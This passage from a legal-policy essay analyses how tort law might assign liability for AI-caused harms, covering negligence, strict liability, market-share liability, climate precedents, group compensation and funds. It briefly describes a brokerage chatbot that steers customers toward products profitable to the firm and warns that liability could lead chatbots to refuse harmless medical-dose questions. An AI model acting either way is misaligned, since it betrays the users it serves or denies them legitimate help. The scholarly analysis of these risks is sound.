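Ramakrishnan also defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. He denies that a developer can escape liability for negligence by saying that nobody could have prevented the harm. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 case, a British judge said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended its model's misaligned behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. Weil's account of negligence therefore seems too narrow, although these precedents do not guarantee that a court would find it negligent to release an AI model.

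Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also works better when a developer might go bankrupt. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but a disaster from the less profitable release would cause $1 trillion of damage and one from the more profitable release would cause $5 trillion. Under strict liability the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company had been careful if it chose the safer release, and it would then owe nothing. This is a good argument against relying on strict liability alone. Weil's punitive damages would be higher for the more dangerous release, because N would be $50 billion rather than $10 billion, but the developer might be unable to pay in either case.

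Strict liability could also make developers pay for their customers' misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and steal. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing the model. A developer that had to pay whenever users harmed themselves might also make its chatbot refuse harmless questions about medicine doses. He also gives the example of a chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, which resembles the hypothetical case.

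Weil would use subsidies to reward AI's wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the incentive to refuse a particular question, and he seems right. His examples are weaker if strict liability covers only exceptional dangers, such as the ability to design new pathogens. But courts would then have to decide which abilities are exceptionally dangerous, and some, such as finding flaws in software, help both attackers and defenders.

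Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that both kinds of liability may discourage companies from testing their models for dangers. A company that finds one creates evidence that claimants can use to prove causation and to seek punitive damages. Yet society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

Weil's formula partly addresses this, because it counts what the developer should have known as well as what the developer knew. Insurers could also require tests. But if a developer didn't run a test, a jury would have to guess what it would have found. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or to hire independent auditors, but doubts this would be enough without regulation.

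### Insurance costs and different rules for different uses

Mark Geistfeld of New York University warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could raise insurance costs and hurt the people it should protect. Customers would be hurt most, since companies would probably pass the cost on in higher prices. The objection is weaker for bystanders, who do not pay those prices and are Weil's main concern. Weil also wants insurance to be expensive for dangerous systems. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compulsory insurance will probably not make companies bear their costs unless they are also liable.

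Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different proposal, under which AI companies would share any loss too large for one of them to pay. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. These payments could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, whereas Weil's punitive damages would go to people injured in earlier, smaller accidents. Weil has suggested that those people need not keep all the money.

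Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different rules for different kinds of AI harm. In Ramakrishnan's summary, some harms would fall under negligence, others under product liability or strict liability, and some would lead to no liability. This fits the case for treating a model that designs pathogens more strictly than a chatbot that misdiagnoses a rash. But one model may do both, so its developer could face several rules at once.

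### Slow harm from many sources

Weil says that tort law works better for concentrated harms than for pollution. He told AXRP that a victim of climate change would basically have to sue the whole world, and he prefers a tax on carbon dioxide. He thinks liability is better suited to AI because he expects its harms to be "more concentrated and traceable (though not perfectly so)".

Weil also describes harms that tort law cannot handle, including political disinformation. In another example, Meta releases an open model that helps Chinese companies catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that injures someone. Meta contributed to the injury, but Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold it liable.

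His reasoning implies that the plan would not help most of the patients in the hypothetical case. Strict liability would not solve their main problem, causation, and without a successful claim, a court would have no compensation to add punitive damages to. Insurance would not make the companies more careful either, because an insurer that expected no successful claims would charge very little.

Punitive damages could still work if a few patients had better evidence. Weil agrees with the older argument that such damages should also account for victims who never sue. In the version of the case where the advice harms only people on a particular medicine, a patient with a saved conversation from Company A's chatbot could win 50,000 euros. If the court added punitive damages for the other 99 illnesses A caused, A would pay the full 5 million euros. This would deter A, but the other patients would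 receive nothing unless the law gave them a share.

Slow AI harms with many contributors are difficult to trace, and a tax would not be an easy substitute for liability. Weil points out that AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in risk, whereas every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage.

### Proposals in US legislatures

Weil told AXRP that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make suing harder. AI may be an exception. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and bills in Michigan and Florida that would let families sue over companion chatbots.

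The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures published in July, is closer to Weil's proposal. It declares the development and release of the most powerful AI models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It does not include the punitive damages or compulsory insurance that Weil proposes.

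Under the bill, harm is catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, causes more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over twelve months can be counted together. If several developers helped build the model that caused the harm, they are jointly and severally liable. Deployers and users are exempt, though people can still sue them under other laws.

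The twelve-month rule allows small injuries to add up to a catastrophe, but it would not help in the hypothetical case, because Company A caused 100 illnesses, B 60 and C 40, and none reaches 500. A developer whose models sickened 400 people every year would never reach the threshold for illness. In a region six times as large, A would have caused 600 illnesses and would pass the threshold, but B and C would not. Even then, the bill does not make it easier for a patient to prove that A's chatbot caused their illness. A state attorney general could also sue A for civil penalties, which might require proof only of the total harm.

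## Market-share and environmental liability as models for AI harms

The EU's directives and Weil's proposal both leave most patients in the hypothetical case with the problem of proving causation. US courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement, first for a drug and later for pollution. With their methods, a court can divide damages among companies when nobody knows which company harmed which person. But most of the patients might have been ill anyway, so to help them a court would also have to compensate the group as a whole, which courts have been reluctant to do.

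### The DES cases

From the 1940s, US doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. As many as six million women took it (Page, *Write This Down*, 2019). In 1971 a physician published the first scientific report linking DES to a rare cancer in women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Hundreds of companies had made chemically identical versions of the drug. By the time the daughters fell ill, memories had faded and records had disappeared, so most could not show which company had supplied their mothers.

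In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California responded with market-share liability, adapting a theory that a law student, Naomi Sheiner, had published two years earlier. A woman could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a portion of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took. A company with 10 per cent of the market might therefore pay 10 per cent of an award for harm caused by another company's pills. Over many cases, however, its payments should roughly match the harm its own pills did.

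New York's highest court went further in 1989. It based each company's liability on its share of the national market, and held a company liable even if the claimant's mother clearly could not have taken its drug.

Few states adopted market-share liability. *Corporate Liability for Climate Change Adaptation Costs* (Dana 2024) cites a court opinion that listed five: Florida, New York, Washington and Wisconsin in DES cases, and Hawaii in a case about a blood product for haemophiliacs. Missouri's supreme court rejected the theory in 1984. Page reports that state courts often left the question to legislatures, and that federal courts would not assume a state accepted the theory. Some judges also thought it unfair. The dissent in *Sindell* objected that five companies out of about 200 would have to answer for the whole industry.

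Courts that accept market-share liability usually require the product to be fungible, meaning that its units are interchangeable and carry the same risk. One of the few extensions beyond medicine concerns MTBE, a petrol additive that pollutes groundwater. Retailers stored petrol from many refineries in the same tanks, and the additive has no chemical signature, so nobody could trace a spill to a refinery, even on the day it happened. New Hampshire's supreme court held in 2015 that MTBE was interchangeable enough for market-share liability. The chatbots' advice in the hypothetical case is similarly hard to trace, because people repeat it without naming its source.

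### Are AI systems interchangeable?

Lior argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few very large companies dominate the industry, their systems use similar methods, and some injuries may appear only years later, as they did with DES. Her examples include AI-assisted gene editing and some harms from facial recognition. She also thinks that companies that learn from one another and follow the same safety standards share some responsibility for a flawed product. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the doctrine outside the DES cases.

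Lior's argument gives too little weight to one difference from DES. The cancer was so rare in young women that a patient whose mother took DES could usually prove that the drug had caused it, even if she could not name the manufacturer. The patients in the hypothetical case can neither name the company nor show that any chatbot made them ill, since the probability that one did is only 17 per cent. The *Sindell* rule therefore would not help most of them.

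Market-share liability could help if the advice harmed only people on a particular medicine, because each of those 300 patients has a two-thirds chance of having been harmed by the advice. Each could collect 25,000 euros from Company A, 15,000 from B and 10,000 from C without knowing which company's advice it was.

The chatbots would also have to be interchangeable. If Company C's advice were twice as harmful per use as the others', the three companies would have caused harm in the ratio 50 to 30 to 40, although their shares of use were 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

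| Company | Payment by share of use | Harm caused if C's advice is twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A | €5 million | €4.2 million |
| B | €3 million | €2.5 million |
| C | €2 million | €3.3 million |

Dividing liability by share of use overcharges A and B, and it also gives C little reason to improve. If C made its advice as safe as theirs, it would prevent about 1.7 million euros of harm, but its own bill would fall by only a fifth of that, because the saving would be shared in the same proportions as the cost. DES makers could not have made their pills safer or more dangerous than one another's, because they all sold the same molecule.

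Because chatbots differ in what they tell people and developers change them frequently, the best candidate for market-share liability may be an open model that many companies run without modification. Page suggests a similar case, in which several manufacturers use 3D printers to make products from identical blueprints. Victims of the open model would not know which company had run it, but every copy would carry much the same risk. However, they would often know who developed the model, and if the flaw was in the model itself, suing the developer might be simpler.

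Lior also expects market-share liability to encourage companies to document and track their products. Whether it does depends on which version a court adopts, because California's rule lets a company with good records avoid liability by proving that its system was not involved, while New York's rule makes the company pay even if it can prove this.

### Pollution and climate change

Each DES daughter's mother took a particular company's pills, whereas every greenhouse gas emission adds to the warming that causes the damage. No emitter is a but-for cause, since the climate would have changed almost as much without its emissions.

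Some legal theorists prefer a looser test than but-for causation, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Suppose a clinic's booking system fails at 1,000 requests an hour, and twelve firms each run an assistant that sends 100. If any one firm had sent none, the system would still have received 1,100 requests and failed, so no firm is a but-for cause. But any ten firms are enough to crash the system, and each of those ten is necessary to the group because nine would send only 900. Every firm belongs to such a group, so all twelve are causes under this test.

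The test favors victims, perhaps too much. If every request counts separately, a patient who made a single booking is also a cause, because that request together with 999 others would have crashed the system. A court would still need a way to decide who should pay and how much.

Dana proposes to divide the costs of adapting to climate change by market share. The warming caused by oil, coal and gas can be expressed in one unit, even though the fuels are not interchangeable. If a unit of gas causes 20 per cent less warming than a unit of oil, it counts as 0.8 units of oil. He argues that fossil fuels suit market-share liability better than DES did, because every producer contributes something to every climate-related harm.

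Dana would make liability several rather than joint and several. The difference is large, because the companies that US cities and states have sued account for far less than half of historical emissions. State-owned producers, such as Saudi Arabia's and Iran's, are hard to sue in American courts. Under joint and several liability, a company responsible for 2 per cent of the emissions could have to pay for the rest. Dana fears that judges would dismiss the suits to avoid this outcome, or that companies would persuade legislatures to block them.

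Dana's main difficulty is deciding when selling fossil fuels became wrongful. The companies allegedly knew in the 1950s that their products contributed to warming, but that is different from knowing that they would cause a crisis. He suggests 1992, when something like an international consensus emerged, as one possible starting date. A court could also give later emissions more weight, or count only those that a well-informed government would not have allowed. It might even decide that the wrong ended once the public knew the facts.

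The same question arises for AI. The hypothetical case assumes that the companies were careless all year. If they could not reasonably have discovered the error before July, and people used the chatbots evenly through the year, the companies would owe about 5 million euros instead of 10 million.

A German case avoided part of this problem. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, feared that a lake swollen by a melting glacier would flood his house. He asked the energy company RWE to pay about half a per cent of the cost of flood protection, roughly its share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He relied on a property owner's right to stop interference, so he did not have to prove that RWE was at fault. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected his claim because the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years was only about 1 per cent. But it accepted that a large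 emitter could in principle owe a share of such costs, even though many others had contributed.

*Climate Damage Lawsuits Reach Supreme Court* (Jones, 2026) reports that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor over climate damage in 2018. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard arguments about whether federal law preempts, or overrides, their state-law claims. It had not ruled by 7 October, and *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026) considered the outcome open. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). A victory for Boulder would let its case continue but would not settle how to divide any damages.

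Even if the climate suits succeed, they may be a poor model for AI because AI has no equivalent of a ton of carbon dioxide. A tax would be difficult for the same reason. A company's number of users, the text its systems produce and the computing power they use can be measured, but none of these tracks harm. For example, one false article that millions of people believe may do more damage than ten thousand that nobody reads.

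The objection is weaker for narrow harms. Researchers can count requests to a booking system, and they could ask each chatbot the same thousand questions about a symptom and compare the errors. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an analysis of 151 audits in which about 8 to 10 per cent of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. A court could weight each company's share of use by its error rate, which would correct the overcharge to A and B if the harm rose in proportion to the errors. It is hard to see what researchers would measure if the harm were a decline in trust across a town.

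### Compensating a group

A Georgetown law professor uses the term "probabilistic wrongs" for harms that statistics reveal in a group but no individual can prove. In one example, a brokerage firm must act in its customers' interests, but its chatbot favours products that earn the firm more. A fair chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000 people, but this one recommends them to 5,000. Nobody can identify the extra 1,000, partly because the chatbot's answers are somewhat random, so the same customer might get different advice on another day.

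Two chatbots can be equally fair overall and still advise a particular person differently, so running each customer through a fair chatbot would not settle whether bias had affected the advice they received. The same is true of recruitment tools. A company could not conclusively show that bias made no difference to an applicant by testing that person with one corrected tool.

The proposed solution is to calculate damages for the group and divide them among its members. The legal scholar David Rosenberg had earlier suggested this approach for toxic substances. If 1,000 of the 5,000 customers lost $1,000 each, the firm would pay $1 million, and all 5,000 would receive $200 each.

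In the hypothetical case, the companies would pay 10 million euros, and each of the 1,200 patients would receive about 8,333 euros. Combined with market-share liability, about 4,167 euros of that would come from A, 2,500 from B and 1,667 from C. This is the first approach considered so far that would compensate the patients without requiring better evidence about individuals. It would also make the companies pay for the harm they caused and no more.

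The compensation would be poorly targeted. The 200 patients whom the advice made ill would receive only a sixth of their losses, while the other 1,000 would receive compensation for illnesses the companies did not cause. The total payment would also depend heavily on the estimated number of extra cases. If the true number were 100 rather than 200, the companies would pay twice what they should.

Claimants also face procedural obstacles. Courts have been reluctant to adopt proportional damages of this kind, and they often hesitate to rely on statistics in class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Class actions work best when the defendant treated everyone similarly, but chatbots give different answers to different people. Many users may have accepted terms that require private arbitration, different states' laws may apply to different claimants, and federal courts may find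 that some claimants have suffered no injury that entitles them to sue.

Legislators could make such cases easier by placing liability on the developer of a shared model, whose training decisions affected everyone. They could also make the use of a prohibited system unlawful in itself, so that claimants would not have to prove that it affected them. The second approach could be expensive if every user collected full damages even though the system harmed only a few.

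The same professor describes "aggregate wrongs", in which no individual has a valid claim but the group might. Suppose an AI company unlawfully trains a model on thousands of little-known books. Removing any one book would not reduce the company's profits, but removing all of them would leave a model not worth selling. This example has many victims and one defendant, the reverse of the booking-system case. Class actions generally cannot create a claim that no member has, so courts would have to stretch existing remedies or legislators would have to write new ones.

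### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without a trial over who harmed them. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed an AI "superfund" modelled on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act of 2024, which charges large fossil fuel companies for the state's climate costs.

A federal court ruled on 31 August that the Clean Air Act and the federal government's power over foreign affairs preempt New York's similar climate superfund law, according to the Justice Department's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026). On 23 September, a second federal judge permanently barred New York from enforcing the law, as Jones reports in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (2026). The federal government has sued Vermont on the same grounds. The Clean Air Act does not cover chatbots, so these rulings would not necessarily defeat a state AI fund,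 although Congress could pass a law that preempted one. A superfund would still need a formula for each company's contribution, which is difficult to devise without a common unit.

Hilbert suggests three models: the US programme for cleaning up toxic sites, the insurance pool for nuclear operators, and the US vaccine fund. A tax on each dose pays for the vaccine fund, which presumes causation in some cases. About 60 per cent of its awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

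A similar fund could pay the patients in the hypothetical case, but the amount would depend on its rules. If it required causation to be at least as likely as not, like a US scheme for radiation victims, it would reject all 1,200 claims. If it paid every patient in full, it would need 60 million euros. It could instead pay each patient 8,333 euros, funded by a charge of 50 cents on each of 20 million health conversations. A flat charge would not reward companies for making chatbots safer, so the fund would do little to prevent similar harms unless it charged riskier companies more.

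### Joint or several liability

Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Dana's approach for AI. They propose joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that cannot be divided. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability in negligence cases, make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides responsibility between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

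Their proposal draws on their November 2026 experiment, in which some mock jurors shifted blame from the AI to the victim or the user after learning that the AI could not be legally at fault. Each participant judged two of four written scenarios, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault with and without the AI. In a third phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments and could then revise those percentages.

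For example, one participant judging the leaked manuscript case originally assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Once the AI was excluded, the shares became 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user. On a loss of $100,000, the victim could then recover $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share. If the user had no money, the victim would receive only $30,000 under several liability but the full $75,000 under joint and several liability.

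Joint and several liability cannot recover the $15,000 the victim lost because more of the blame was assigned to them. In 24 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, blame moved only to the victim, so the proposal would not address the shift in those verdicts.

The third phase produced little evidence that jurors would exaggerate a wealthy company's fault so that the victim could collect from it. When participants learned of a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. But the estimates are imprecise. For a rule with a 51 per cent threshold, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 15 percentage points in verdicts favourable to the victim. The participants also worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together. And each scenario had only one deployer and one user, so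 the experiment provides little evidence about how jurors would treat hundreds of minor contributors.

The two proposals may suit different cases. Dana concedes that joint and several liability would be more appealing if one defendant accounted for most of the harm. Company A, with half the chatbot use, comes much closer to that than any oil company does. For a firm whose assistants sent one in a thousand of the requests to the clinic's booking system, several liability seems fairer, even though the injured patient might collect very little.
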